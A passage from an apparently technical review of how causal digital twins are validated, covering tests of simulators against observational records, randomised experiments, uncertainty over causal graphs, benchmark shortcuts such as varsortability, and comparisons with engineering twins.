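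It is less clear that Pulse gets the effects of the treatments wrong. The version tested lets the user enter a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, respiration rate and two blood pressures. It starts everything else, including chloride and temperature, at a default value. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern quantities that start at a default, so Pulse may often have been wrong before any simulated treatment. It still fails the definition, which requires the right distribution of outcomes given what the user could enter. But entering more of the patient's measurements might fix much of the problem.

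The lack of rejections for heart rate doesn't show that Pulse simulates it well, because the bounds may have been too wide to reveal errors. The test was cautious in other ways too. Manski's method needs a lowest and a highest possible value, so the researchers cut off each quantity at roughly its 20th and 80th percentiles, which hides errors in extreme values. Their main results also used confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size but wide. The bootstrap, a less conservative method, gave 281 rejections instead of 85.

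Cornish and colleagues also tried simply comparing Pulse's output with the records of patients who received the same treatments. In two examples, the simulated and real glucose distributions look almost the same, but the test rejected Pulse in only one. For bicarbonate, the test rejected Pulse where its averages were closer to the real ones, but did not reject it where the match was visibly worse.

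A simulator can closely match the data and still fail, but it can't fail if the averages match exactly, because the average among patients who received the treatment always lies between the bounds. In the glucose example, the averages must have differed slightly, and the bounds were narrow enough for that difference to cause a failure. The mismatch that survived has the same explanation as the brake-pad problem. Patients who received a treatment may differ from those who didn't, so a correct simulator doesn't have to match them.

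### Past data and future shifts

Cornish and colleagues point out that their method assumes no distribution shift between the test and the twin's use. If patients start to respond differently to treatment, a different twin becomes correct. A stress test simulates this sort of change, so a twin could pass every test on past records and still be wrong about the new conditions.

How much this matters depends on what changes. An interventionally correct twin also gives the right results when the rule for choosing actions changes, as long as the new rule uses only information that the twin simulates. If the actions are test orders, a hospital's new testing policy can be a change of this kind, but a loss of faith in therapy among employees is not, nor is a new virus that alters what a fever means. Old records can't show that a twin models changes like the last two incorrectly, but they can show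 that it is wrong about the mechanisms the tester leaves alone. Checking those mechanisms is worthwhile because a simulator that is wrong about current patients is a poor starting point for simulating future ones.

The bounds are also least informative for unusual actions. If nobody in the data received a treatment, the range includes every possible value, so no twin can fail the test. Comparing simulated with real performance, as has been done for X-ray scanners, tests a twin's prediction about a shift more directly, but this is possible only if the shift has already happened somewhere.

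### One causal relation at a time

A rejection in the Pulse study identifies a quantity, a group and a treatment, but not the faulty part of the simulator. In *Reliable Counterparts*, Somers, Clark and colleagues (2022) looked for the faulty part in a digital twin of the UR10, a six-jointed industrial robot arm that works close to people. They treated the software that plans the arm's movements as a black box because they had no access to its source code.

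An expert first drew a causal graph of how the twin should behave. For two neighbouring joints, the graph included each joint's rotation at the start, midpoint and end of a movement. To avoid dangerous movements, the twin should make each joint's path depend on where the other joint starts and ends. The researchers then ran the twin 105 times with random starting positions and targets, and used the graph and the results to estimate the effect of one variable on another. If the 95% confidence interval for an effect excluded zero, they counted this as evidence that the relation exists in the twin.

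| Change in the cause: 2.8 radians | Estimated effect (radians) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| End of joint 1 → halfway point of joint 1 | −1.45 | −1.92 to −0.98 |
| Start of joint 1 → halfway point of joint 2 | −0.14 | −0.62 to 0.34 |

They concluded that the twin plans the path of joint 2 without accounting for where joint 1 starts. A twin with this fault could classify a movement as safe when the real arm might hit someone. The developers now know which relation to examine, and this is far more useful than an overall accuracy score.

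The evidence for the fault is weaker than it looks. The researchers report 14 sizes of change for each relation, but the estimated effects are all proportional to the size of the change, so they amount to a single estimate. The confidence interval for the missing relation also allows an effect about 40% as large as the one they did find. More runs would have settled this cheaply, because the arm was not connected to the twin. (They kept the number low on purpose, to imitate a system in which every run is expensive.)

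The relation that passed also has a problem. Its estimate is negative, although increasing a joint's end position should normally increase its halfway point. The sign may only reflect the order in which the two values were subtracted. But a test that only checks whether an effect differs from zero would also pass an arm that moved in the wrong direction.

Somers and colleagues compared the twin with an expert's expectations rather than with a real arm, so their test finds errors the expert could have anticipated. The test would be of little use on the survey twin, because anyone can read that twin's arrows off its graph. It could help more with a deep SCM, where a tester may want to know whether the network uses an attribute that the graph connects to the image.

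### Levels of validation

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, April 2026) combines several kinds of check into one scheme for twins that simulate a person's outcome both with and without a treatment.

| Level | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Compares the overall distribution of outcomes with reality, separately for treated and untreated people |
| 1 | Repeats the comparison within subgroups |
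| 2 | Compares each person's simulated outcome with the real one |
| 3 | Compares the simulated effect of the treatment with the effect in a randomised trial or a credible substitute |
| 4 | Varies the assumptions that no data can test, and reports how much the results change |

Levels 0 to 2 can be badly misleading, because they compare the twin only with people who received each treatment. Suppose the hidden-cause model is true and $X$ is the treatment. A twin built on the direct model gives $Y = 1$ for 80% of people with the treatment and 20% without it. These shares exactly match those among real treated and untreated people, so the twin passes Levels 0 and 1 and predicts individuals as well as anyone could from $X$. But it puts the treatment's effect at 60 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. The correct twin gives 50% with or without the treatment and fails at Level 0.

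Laudy warns that accuracy for the treatment people received may not carry over to the treatment they didn't receive. The framework's error bounds include a penalty for this, but the penalty cannot be measured directly. Under the framework, a twin that passes the lower levels but fails Level 3 shows a sign of the problem. So a twin without a Level 3 check has not really been causally tested, no matter how many subgroups it matches.

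Level 4 covers questions about individuals that depend on how a model reuses its noise. In Laudy's example, two simulators give a treatment the same average benefit of 1, and they agree on the distribution of outcomes in both the treated and untreated groups. They get identical results at every level up to 3, including the randomised trial. Yet 87% of people benefit in one simulator, while in the other 61% benefit and 39% are worse off. Laudy therefore recommends reporting the full range that the data allow for the share of people who benefit, which here is 60% to 100%.

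The framework is still a proposal. Laudy discusses language models as one possible kind of simulator and writes that none has yet passed the full set of checks for a specific causal question.

### What randomised experiments add

Researchers can easily distinguish the two models from the start of this section if they assign $X$ by tossing a coin, because the hidden cause can then no longer influence $X$. Even a million passively collected records wouldn't let them do this. Suppose they assign $X = 1$ to 30 people. The direct model predicts that about 24 of them will have $Y = 1$, and the hidden-cause model predicts about 15. If the researchers choose the direct model whenever the number is 20 or more, they will pick the wrong model at most about 5% of the time.

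A trial shows the effects of the actions it includes on the kind of people who took part, at the time they took part. It can't settle individual counterfactuals. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, those require a structural model or at least knowledge of its properties. Taufiq notes that trials can also be expensive, slow or unethical. Nobody could randomly assign technology workers to have a condition that interferes with their work.

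A twin usually has to answer questions about many more interventions than anyone could try. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, ask when a few interventions are enough to vouch for the rest. Their method starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find an intervention on which at least two of the remaining models disagree, normally the cheapest one.
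2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every model that predicted a different result.
4. Stop when no intervention below a chosen cost would separate the models that are left.

If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model correctly predicts the effect of every permitted intervention below that cost, including those nobody carried out.

The researchers tested this on neural networks that read images of handwritten digits, in which the ink colour identified the digit as well as its shape did. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from them. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network was reading it.

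The true model may not be among the candidates. In the two-column example, the truth might be a mixture in which $X$ has some effect and a hidden cause accounts for the rest, so that 65% of people have $Y = 1$ under $do(X = 1)$. A tester who considered only the two original models could then certify a wrong one. Khanzadeh and colleagues found the same problem in networks that bypassed a component on which every candidate model relied, where some certificates were wrong without any warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these, so random checks are worth running even after a method has issued a certificate.

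Images are easy to edit, whereas a hospital can try only a few policies on real patients, though it can often try one on a small scale. For example, it could loosen its criteria for a laboratory test in a randomly chosen half of its wards, after using the twin to predict how much the classifier's precision will fall there. This would test the twin's prediction about a changed mechanism, which records from before the change cannot do. The hospital would have good reason to stop using the twin for that purpose if the prediction were wrong. A correct prediction would give it some reason to trust the twin about a slightly larger change of the same kind, but not about a change in the disease itself.

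## How much does the result depend on the graph and equations chosen?

Most testers need an answer before anyone can experiment on the real system. They can instead build several twins that fit the same records and check whether the results agree.

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described what he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. As *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) puts the problem, if many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret. The *Rashomon set* contains every model that does nearly as well as the best one. In the notation of *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery,

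$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{h \in \mathcal{H} : R(h) \le \inf_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} R(h') + \varepsilon\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models under consideration, $R(h)$ is a model's average loss and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. This definition concerns predictors. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) draws what it calls an inexact analogy with the many causal models that are compatible with one distribution. Two twins in such a set can differ in their arrows, their equations or both.

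Liao, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning All Credible Bayesian Network Structures for Model Averaging*, call a graph credible if the data are at most, say, 20 times as probable under the best-scoring graph as under that one. With limited data, many graphs can score close to the best, and the probability that the best one is right is often near zero. More records will eliminate some of these graphs, but never those that imply the same independences as the true graph.

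### Four graphs, similar breaking points

Lafrance and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They built three more twins of the survey by changing the settings of the PC algorithm, refitted the equations, and again weakened the link from work interference to treatment.

| Graph | Significance level | Constraints from outside the data | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | All | about −0.35 |
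| Variant A | 0.10 | Age and gender have no causes | about −0.35 |
| Variant B | 0.20 | None | about −0.30 |
| Variant C | 0.20 | Treatment causes benefits | about −0.40 |

Variant C is deliberately implausible, since it has employees' treatment cause their employers to provide mental-health benefits. Lafrance and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists under reasonable variations in the graph and depends on the classifier rather than on the details of how the data arise. They also say the check partly protects against moderate violations of their assumptions.

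The four graphs gave values within 0.10 of each other. The 50 repetitions with the original graph had a standard deviation of 0.063, so four runs of a single twin would typically span about 0.13. This comparison is rough because the repetitions used a slightly different rule for the breaking point. The check therefore found no effect of the graph, but it could easily have missed a small one.

### Why most of the arrows drop out

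In the original graph, treatment has no effects. Write $x$ for all the inputs and $pa_Y$ for the values of treatment's parents. Changing only the equation for treatment gives

$$P_\delta(x, y) = P(x)\,P_\delta(y \mid pa_Y).$$

The classifier $C$ sees only $x$, so its precision is

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\,C(x)=1} P(x)\,P_\delta(Y=1 \mid pa_Y)}{\sum_{x:\,C(x)=1} P(x)}.$$

The arrows among the inputs affect this formula only through $P(x)$. If two twins reproduce $P(x)$ and have the same equation for treatment, they must give the same robustness curve, even if they differ in every arrow among the inputs.

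The choice of parents for treatment still matters. But interference must have been one of them in all four graphs, because otherwise there would have been no link to weaken, and an irrelevant extra parent usually gets a coefficient near zero.

The argument is exact only for the original graph, where treatment cannot have effects. Variants A and B allow treatment to have effects, and Variant C gives it one. If treatment has an effect, weakening the link also changes the answers about benefits. This should make little difference, because benefits contribute only about a seventh as much to the classifier's predictions as interference does.

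We should therefore expect similar breaking points whether or not any of the graphs is right, and a graph that its builders consider wrong did pass. Even so, doubts about the arrows among the inputs are no reason to doubt the breaking point in the Self Help scenario. But the check can't protect against an unmeasured confounder, since all four graphs contain the same 23 variables. It also doesn't show that the breaking point depends mainly on the classifier, since it varied neither the classifier nor the form of the equation for treatment.

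### A change for which the graph matters

Suppose half of a group of employees work for an employer that provides mental-health benefits. Of these, 80% know how to get care, compared with 20% of the others. Of those who know how, 70% seek treatment, compared with 30% of those who don't know. A crude classifier flags everyone whose employer provides benefits.

Benefits may inform people about care, or people who already know about care may choose employers that pay for it. The graphs for these two explanations imply the same independences and fit the same records perfectly, and treatment affects no other variable in either graph.

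| Precision | Benefits → knowledge | Knowledge → benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 62% | 62% |
| Knowledge matters less (60% and 40% seek treatment) | 56% | 56% |
| Every employer provides benefits | 62% | 50% |

The twins give the same results when the tester changes the equation for treatment, but different results for a law that makes every employer provide benefits. If benefits spread knowledge of how to get care, 80% of employees will have that knowledge and 62% will seek treatment. If they don't, both figures will stay at 50%, but the classifier will now flag everyone.

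Lafrance and colleagues ran one simulation in which the arrows among the inputs could matter. Employers' resources on seeking help influence treatment only through another variable, so weakening that influence may have meant changing an input's equation. Repeating this simulation with all four graphs would have been a more demanding check than repeating the Self Help scenario.

### High scores on simulated graphs

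When the arrows matter, a tester may be tempted to choose the discovery method with the best benchmark scores. But some methods owe their scores on simulated data to a shortcut, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, discovered. If $A$ causes $B$ through $B := wA + N_B$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(N_B).$$

In a chain of three variables with weights of 1.5 and noise variances of 1, the variances along the chain are 1, 3.25 and 8.3. Sorting the variables by variance therefore recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

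Reisach and colleagues define *varsortability* as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 0.5 means variance does not help find the causal order, and 1 means it reveals the order completely. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, which used common settings. A simple program that sorts by variance and then runs regressions did as well as NOTEARS and the related method GOLEM. When the researchers rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS performed far worse, and neither method recovered the true graph. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was only 0.57.

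This matters for surveys because variance depends on how the analyst codes the answers. A yes-or-no answer coded 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. The survey's question about company size has six options, and if these were coded 0 to 5 and equally common, the variance would be 2.9. NOTEARS would tend to draw arrows towards questions with more options. PC avoids this problem if its independence tests ignore the scale of the variables. But Lafrance and colleagues describe their framework as compatible with any discovery method, so other users could encounter it.

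The shortcut still appears in new benchmarks. In *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark for data recorded over time, varsortability averages 0.93. DYNOTEARS, a method for such data, had an F1 score of 0.99 on the raw data and 0.82 after rescaling, when a baseline with a random order scored 0.79. (The baseline does so well partly because the shortcut could affect only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph.)

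Rescaling the variables doesn't remove every clue to their causal order. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) proves that an effect always has at least as many relatives as its cause, where a variable's relatives are its causes, its effects and everything that shares a cause with it. In random graphs of the density researchers commonly use, effects usually have more relatives, so counting how many variables each one is correlated with gives a good guess at the causal order. Published graphs of real systems scored from 0.50 to 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 again means no information.

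Which method performs best can also depend on the test graphs. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compared two methods on simulated data with 50 variables. DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, can in principle determine every arrow when its assumptions hold, as they did here. FLOP aims only to find the class of graphs that imply the same independences as the true graph. FLOP still did better on random graphs, because few other graphs were in that class. On simple chains, the class contained 50 graphs, so FLOP had to guess the directions and DirectLiNGAM did better. Unless a tester knows which kind of graph the real process resembles, such a ranking is weak evidence that the arrows in a twin are correct.

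### What does it mean to halve a link?

The coding of the answers also affects the stress test. Suppose an answer $x$ runs from 0 (no interference with work) to 4 (constant interference), and the log-odds of treatment are $-2 + x$. Halving the coefficient of $x$ to 0.5 lowers the log-odds at $x = 4$ from 2 to 0 but leaves those at $x = 0$ unchanged at −2.

Now code the same answers from −2 to 2. The log-odds are $0 + (x - 2)$, which is the same equation and fits any data equally well. But halving its coefficient gives log-odds of 1 at $x = 4$ and −1 at $x = 0$, so treatment becomes more common among people without interference. In general, if the analyst codes the answer $c$ as zero, scaling the coefficient $\beta$ by $1 + \delta$ changes the log-odds by

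$$\delta\,\beta\,(x - c).$$

Changing the coefficient does not change the treatment rate for the answer coded as zero. The table shows three ways of halving the coefficient. The classifier flags answers 3 and 4, all five answers are equally common, and the precision threshold is 70%.

| | Before | Coded 0 to 4 | Coded −2 to 2 | Coded 4 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment rate, $x = 0$ | 11.9% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
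| Treatment rate, $x = 1$ | 26.9% | 18.2% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Treatment rate, $x = 2$ | 50.0% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Treatment rate, $x = 3$ | 73.1% | 37.8% | 62.2% | 81.8% |
| Treatment rate, $x = 4$ | 88.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| Precision | 80.6% | 43.9% | 67.7% | 84.9% |
| Breaking point | | −0.18 | −0.42 | None |

With the reversed code, "weakening the link by half" raises precision. The breaking points vary much more than they did across the four graphs, even though the people, the fit and the causal graph are the same.

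The survey twin has the same ambiguity. About half of its simulated respondents sought treatment both before and after the weakening, which suggests a pivot somewhere in the middle. A different code could have moved the breaking point far from −0.35.

Thams and colleagues allow a version that avoids the problem, in which $1 + \delta$ multiplies the whole log-odds, including the intercept. The result is then the same under every code, but a negative $\delta$ moves each probability towards 50%. For a disease with log-odds of −4, halving the log-odds would raise the prevalence from 1.8% to 11.9%, so a tester who means only to weaken a link may make the disease much more common.

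### Equations that fit and still mislead

Linear equations can hide failures that arise when two inputs act together. Suppose 90% of people have access to care, and half of those with access and half of those without report interference with their work. Of the people with both interference and access, 80% receive treatment, compared with 20% of people in every other group. A classifier that predicts treatment for everyone who reports interference has a precision of 74%.

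A logistic regression with one coefficient for each input reproduces this 74% exactly, because such a regression always matches the observed total for each yes-or-no input. However, it puts the treatment rate at 36% instead of 20% for people with interference but no access, who are too few to affect the baseline much. If the share of people with access falls to 50%, the real precision falls to 50%, but the twin gives 57%. With a required precision of 55%, the classifier would pass the simulated test even though its real precision is too low.

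An omitted confounder can cause the opposite error. In the hidden-cause example, where $X$ had no effect on $Y$, weakening the supposed link lowered precision from 80% to 65% in the simulation but left precision unchanged in reality.

Lafrance and colleagues advise treating a twin's robustness estimates "as a lower bound for specific causal hypotheses", but these two examples show that the bound can fail. If the advice means that the classifier can tolerate at least as much change as the twin predicts, the interaction example contradicts it, because the twin there overestimates the classifier's tolerance. The advice could also mean that the real damage will be at least as great as the simulated damage, but in the confounder example it is smaller.

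A stress test does give a bound in a limited sense. If a tester measures every change on one agreed scale but tries only some of the possible changes, the smallest change found to break the classifier can't be smaller than the smallest one a complete search would find. The result is therefore an upper limit on robustness, and only within the twin. The other suggestion, to use the estimates as discussion tools, is easier to defend.

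### Several graphs, and ranges instead of points

One remedy is to simulate the same change in every plausible graph. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes IDA, a method that computes an effect for each graph compatible with the independences in the data. Liao and colleagues' program can list near-optimal graphs for networks of almost 60 variables, so it may work for a survey with 23 variables.

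Experts can also define the set of graphs. In *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025), the user lists which arrows are certain and which are impossible, and a program searches for the smallest and largest effect over all the remaining graphs. In their example with four variables, three arrows are certain and two are impossible. There may also be an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_3$, and one in either direction between $X_1$ and $X_4$. Ruling out loops leaves five graphs, few enough to try them all. The number of graphs grows so fast as more arrows are uncertain that larger problems need a continuous search like the one in NOTEARS. The method assumes that the data include every relevant variable, so the range doesn't account for hidden causes.

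The graphs should differ in a way that affects the result of the change under test. For the law on benefits, a hundred graphs that all have the arrow from benefits to knowledge would give a falsely narrow range of results.

When experts can't agree whether an arrow exists, including it is often safer than leaving it out. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) computed bounds on an effect with the correct graph and with two wrong ones. The outer limits were 0.01 and 0.41 with the correct graph, −0.23 and 0.59 with one superfluous arrow, and −0.35 and 0.67 with two. The wrong graphs gave wider ranges, but these still contained the range from the correct graph. This is a single small example, and it doesn't apply to reversed arrows. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) warns that analysts who rely on an inferred graph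 may adjust for the wrong variables without realising it, which can bias their estimates.

It is also possible to average over graphs. If $\tau$ is the quantity of interest and $D$ the data, the total uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau \mid D) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\tau \mid G, D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid G, D]\big),$$

where the outer mean and variance are taken over the graphs $G$, weighted by their probabilities. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* points out that reporting results for a single graph leaves out the second term. In the benefits example, giving the two graphs equal weight produces an average precision of 56% for the new law, with a standard deviation of 6 points between the graphs. Neither graph predicts 56%, however, and no amount of data on the three variables can determine the weights. Reporting both 50% and 62% is more informative.

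The tester can address the coding problem by stating each change as a change in probabilities. For example, "Among people who report constant interference, the treatment rate falls from 88% to 60%, and the other groups stay the same" means the same thing whichever coding is used. An expert can also judge whether the change is plausible, which is hard to do for a coefficient. Thams and colleagues' shift functions can implement such a change.

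The tester can check the effect of the equations by fitting a second twin that allows inputs to interact and comparing the two robustness curves. Kugler and colleagues recommend testing discovery methods on data that violate the methods' assumptions. A tester could do the same for the whole procedure by simulating a process with a known hidden cause or interaction, building a twin from its records, and comparing the breaking point found with the twin to the true one.

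A wide range of results can show what to investigate next. For example, the disagreement about the law on benefits is due to a single arrow in the graph, so the tester could ask new employees what they knew about mental-health care before they took the job.

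## What carries over from engineering digital twins, and what does not?

Lafrance and colleagues took the term "digital twin" from engineering, where simulators have advantages that a twin of a survey lacks. For a jet engine, physics supplies most of the causal arrows and many of the equations, so an engineer doesn't need a table of records to find out whether burning fuel produces heat or the reverse. Sensors on the engine also show how accurate the simulation is.

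### Where the idea came from

Michael Grieves introduced the idea behind digital twins in 2002, in talks about how manufacturers manage information about a product from its design to its disposal. Each product would have a virtual counterpart, and data would pass between the two. One example he gave was the crash test, which destroys a real car but can be repeated on a virtual one as often as engineers like. According to *Digital and Physical Twins*, the concept at first had no name. Grieves later called it the Mirrored Spaces Model and then the Information Mirroring Model, before adopting "digital twin", which John Vickers of NASA had coined.

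NASA and the US Air Force were planning vehicles that would be lighter, carry higher loads and last longer in harsher conditions. Glaessgen and Stargel (2012), in *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles*, object that vehicle certification usually assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. Testing a classifier on held-out data relies on the same assumption, so the two fields started from a similar problem. NASA's solution was a simulation that combines physical models with sensor readings and fleet history to mirror the life of one actual vehicle, its "flying twin".

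Each of these early twins modeled a single object. *The Digital Twin Concept* (Kobryn, 2020) still describes simulating "a specific product or system". The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' definition from the same year, which appears on slides from the National Academies, required an "individual/unique physical asset".

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) adapts that definition, describing a digital twin as a set of "virtual information constructs" that imitates the structure and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system. Data from the real system must update the twin, and the twin's predictions must inform decisions about the real system. A hospital's patients and doctors could count as a social system, so an SCM that imitates a population can still be a digital twin under this definition.

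Several experts told the Academies' committee that the term "digital twin" has no agreed definition.

### Models, shadows and twins

A common classification is based on how data move between the real system and the simulator. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, their review of research on engineering twins, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) take this classification from Kritzinger and colleagues.

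| | From the real system to the simulator | From the simulator to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Digital model | Manual | Manual |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | Manual |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic |

An SCM fitted to last year's hospital records is a digital model. If a program refits it every night, it becomes a digital shadow. To be a digital twin in this strict sense, it would also have to change something in the hospital automatically, such as the rule for ordering tests.

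The survey twin is a digital model. Lafrance and colleagues fitted it once, to answers from 2014, and nothing flows back unless somebody reads the results and acts on them. They use the term "digital twin" in a "specific, limited sense", so they don't claim more than this.

The National Academies are less strict about automation. People can be part of the loop, and the loop can be slow, as when doctors update a cancer patient's twin after each scan, then plan treatment. The twin can also influence how people observe the real system. So if a company used its simulator to decide which questions to ask its employees, then refitted the simulator to their answers, it could reasonably call the simulator a digital twin. Fitting the simulator once to old records would still not be enough.

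Many engineering projects fall short too. Chen and colleagues cite a review by Kreuzer and colleagues in which fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the simulator to the real system.

### An engine and a survey

| | Twin of a jet engine | SCM twin of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| What it imitates | One particular engine | The process behind about 1,250 people's answers |
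| Updating | New sensor readings | None after the first fit |
| Influence on the real system | Maintenance and operating decisions | None directly; a company may change its classifier or its monitoring |
| Validation | Later readings from the same engine, and planned tests | Other records from the same survey |
| Grounds for extrapolation | Physical laws and separately measured properties | The assumption that the unchanged equations keep holding |

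Counterfactuals about one patient are the closest equivalent to an engineering twin of one object. Abduction infers the patient's noise terms from the record, much as engineers infer an engine's hidden wear from its temperatures and pressures. But engineers can gradually narrow down an engine's state with new readings from every flight, while a survey respondent answers only once.

For updating, Chen and colleagues write the simulated behaviour of a machine as

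$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k; \theta_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the machine's state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action taken, and $\theta_k$ contains physical quantities such as wear or heat transfer. Suppose an engine begins to run hotter than predicted. Engineers can re-estimate $\theta_k$, on the theory that a part has worn, or add a correction term to $f$, on the theory that the equations leave something out. Chen and colleagues warn that operating data may not reveal which explanation is right. So physical twins have their own version of the problem that several models can fit the same records.

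A stress test needs live data less than a controller does, because it examines a change that hasn't happened yet. It still needs a baseline that describes the present, and data on technology workers from 2014 may not represent today's well. Refitting the twin to later records would also show which coefficients had changed and by how much, which would help a tester choose realistic changes to simulate.

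Automatically refitting a simulator on a bad batch of data can make it worse. Chen and colleagues describe one safeguard, in which engineers keep the current model running, update a copy, and switch to the copy only after it passes checks on newly collected data. A hospital could maintain an SCM twin in the same way.

### Why machines are easier to check

Suppose that ten minutes of heating always takes a tank of water from 60°C to 64°C. Records of tanks heated from 60°C then show exactly what heating would have done to tanks left unheated at 60°C, whatever the operator's reasons for turning on the heater. Cornish and colleagues rule out unmeasured confounding for deterministic processes like this one, because the recorded state and the action completely determine the next state.

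Patient records are rarely so complete. A doctor may give a drug to only one of two patients with identical records because that patient looks pale, and the illness causing the paleness also affects recovery.

What matters is how completely the records describe the system's state, not whether the system is a machine. Even a car's records can be incomplete, as in the example of the unrecorded brake pads. But an engineer can usually measure the pads, or test the same car on the same track with both old and new ones.

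Engineers validate digital twins against measurements as well as physical laws, often by giving the simulator and the machine the same commands and comparing their responses. The National Academies distinguish *verification*, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from *validation*, which checks that the model represents the real world well enough for its purpose. A program can pass verification and still fail validation if, for example, it solves the right equations with the wrong friction coefficient. Lafrance and colleagues write that physical twins are validated against immutable laws of physics, whereas the builders of a twin of tabular data have to both discover and verify its causal laws. This contrast makes the engineering case sound easier than it is.

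According to the National Academies, methods for assessing a model's accuracy are mature for some kinds of equations, such as those for a single component of a larger system, but less mature for empirical models. An SCM fitted to a survey is an empirical model. The Academies also say that validation outside the tested conditions needs research, even for engineering twins.

Chen and colleagues point out that engineers can plan offline tests to cover a machine's whole operating range, but data from normal operation may cover only a narrow part of it. A twin can therefore track a machine closely for months without anyone learning how well it would predict an emergency.

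### Going beyond the data

A simple physical formula gives a car's braking distance as

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.7 and an analyst who doesn't know the formula fits a straight line to the distances at 10, 15 and 20 metres per second.

| Speed (m/s) | Physical formula | Fitted line |
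|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 m | 6.7 m |
| 15 | 16.4 m | 17.6 m |
| 20 | 29.1 m | 28.5 m |
| 40 | 116.5 m | 72.2 m |

The distance the line predicts is never off by more than 1.2 metres at the observed speeds, but it is 44 metres too short at 40 metres per second. The arrow from speed to distance is correct and there is no confounding, so better causal discovery would not have helped.

Engineers can also use the formula to simulate a changed mechanism. On a wet road $\mu$ might fall to 0.4, which would raise the braking distance at 20 metres per second to 51 metres. Engineers can measure $\mu$ separately by dragging a tyre over wet asphalt, but testers have no such separate measurement for the link between work interference and treatment. They can weaken the link by 35%, but they have no law of psychology to predict what a weaker link would look like or what else would change with it.

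Physical formulas also have limits. With enough water on the road, the tyres lose contact with the surface, and different equations describe the car's motion. The laws of physics still hold, but the engineer's model leaves some of them out.

Without such laws, a tester still has some grounds for extrapolation, though weaker ones. Laudy argues that a simulator's accuracy under one treatment is more likely to carry over to another if the two are similar, like two doses of a drug, and if the validation data include some people who received each. Extrapolating between a drug and an operation is riskier because they may work through different mechanisms. Laudy also suggests running the simulator under two conditions known to have the same results, such as two identical placebos. If its accuracy differs between them, the tester has little reason to trust it under a new condition.

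Laudy proves a bound on the error in an estimated treatment effect when the simulation has been checked both with and without the treatment. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the simulated rates are within 5 percentage points of the real ones in both cases, the estimated effect is off by at most 10 points. If nobody has received the treatment, the 5-point margin for the treated rate is a guess. By the same reasoning, a hospital that has loosened its testing criteria once before has better grounds for simulating another small loosening than for simulating a new disease.

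### Systems in between

Some simulators combine a causal graph with a machine that engineers understand fairly well. Jakovljevic, Kostadinov and colleagues, in *Towards Building a Digital Twin of Complex System using Causal Modelling*, propose an SCM of the alerts in a telecommunications network. An alert can come on because of a new fault, because a fault has spread from another component, or because an earlier fault persists. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ equal 1 for the causes that are active and 0 for the others, the chance of an alert is

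$$P(y = 1 \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = 1 - (1 - \lambda)\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - \nu_i)^{x_i}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance of a new fault and $\nu_i$ is the chance that cause $i$ spreads. This is called a *noisy-OR* because any active cause can set off the alert but may fail to. Suppose a power fault spreads to a base station 90% of the time, a server overload spreads to it 60% of the time, and the chance of a new fault is 1%. The base station then raises an alert 90.1% of the time after a power fault alone, 60.4% after an overload alone, and 96.0% after both.

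The last figure doesn't require records of both causes occurring together, which is useful because faults are rare. The noisy-OR serves part of the purpose that a physical law serves in the braking example. It assumes that the causes act independently, so the 96.0% figure is wrong if a backup battery fails only when the server is overloaded.

Jakovljevic and colleagues tested whether they could recover such a model from data generated by the same kind of model. Two discovery methods, PCMCI and PCMCI+, found the graph accurately even as it grew to 50 alerts, while DYNOTEARS found only about 20% of the true arrows. The simulated faults were easy to trace, since each spread at least 95% of the time. The approach is a promising way to model a network, but it has not yet produced a digital twin, because the researchers left to future work both the use of real alarm logs and the changes in structure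 and parameters that a stress test needs.

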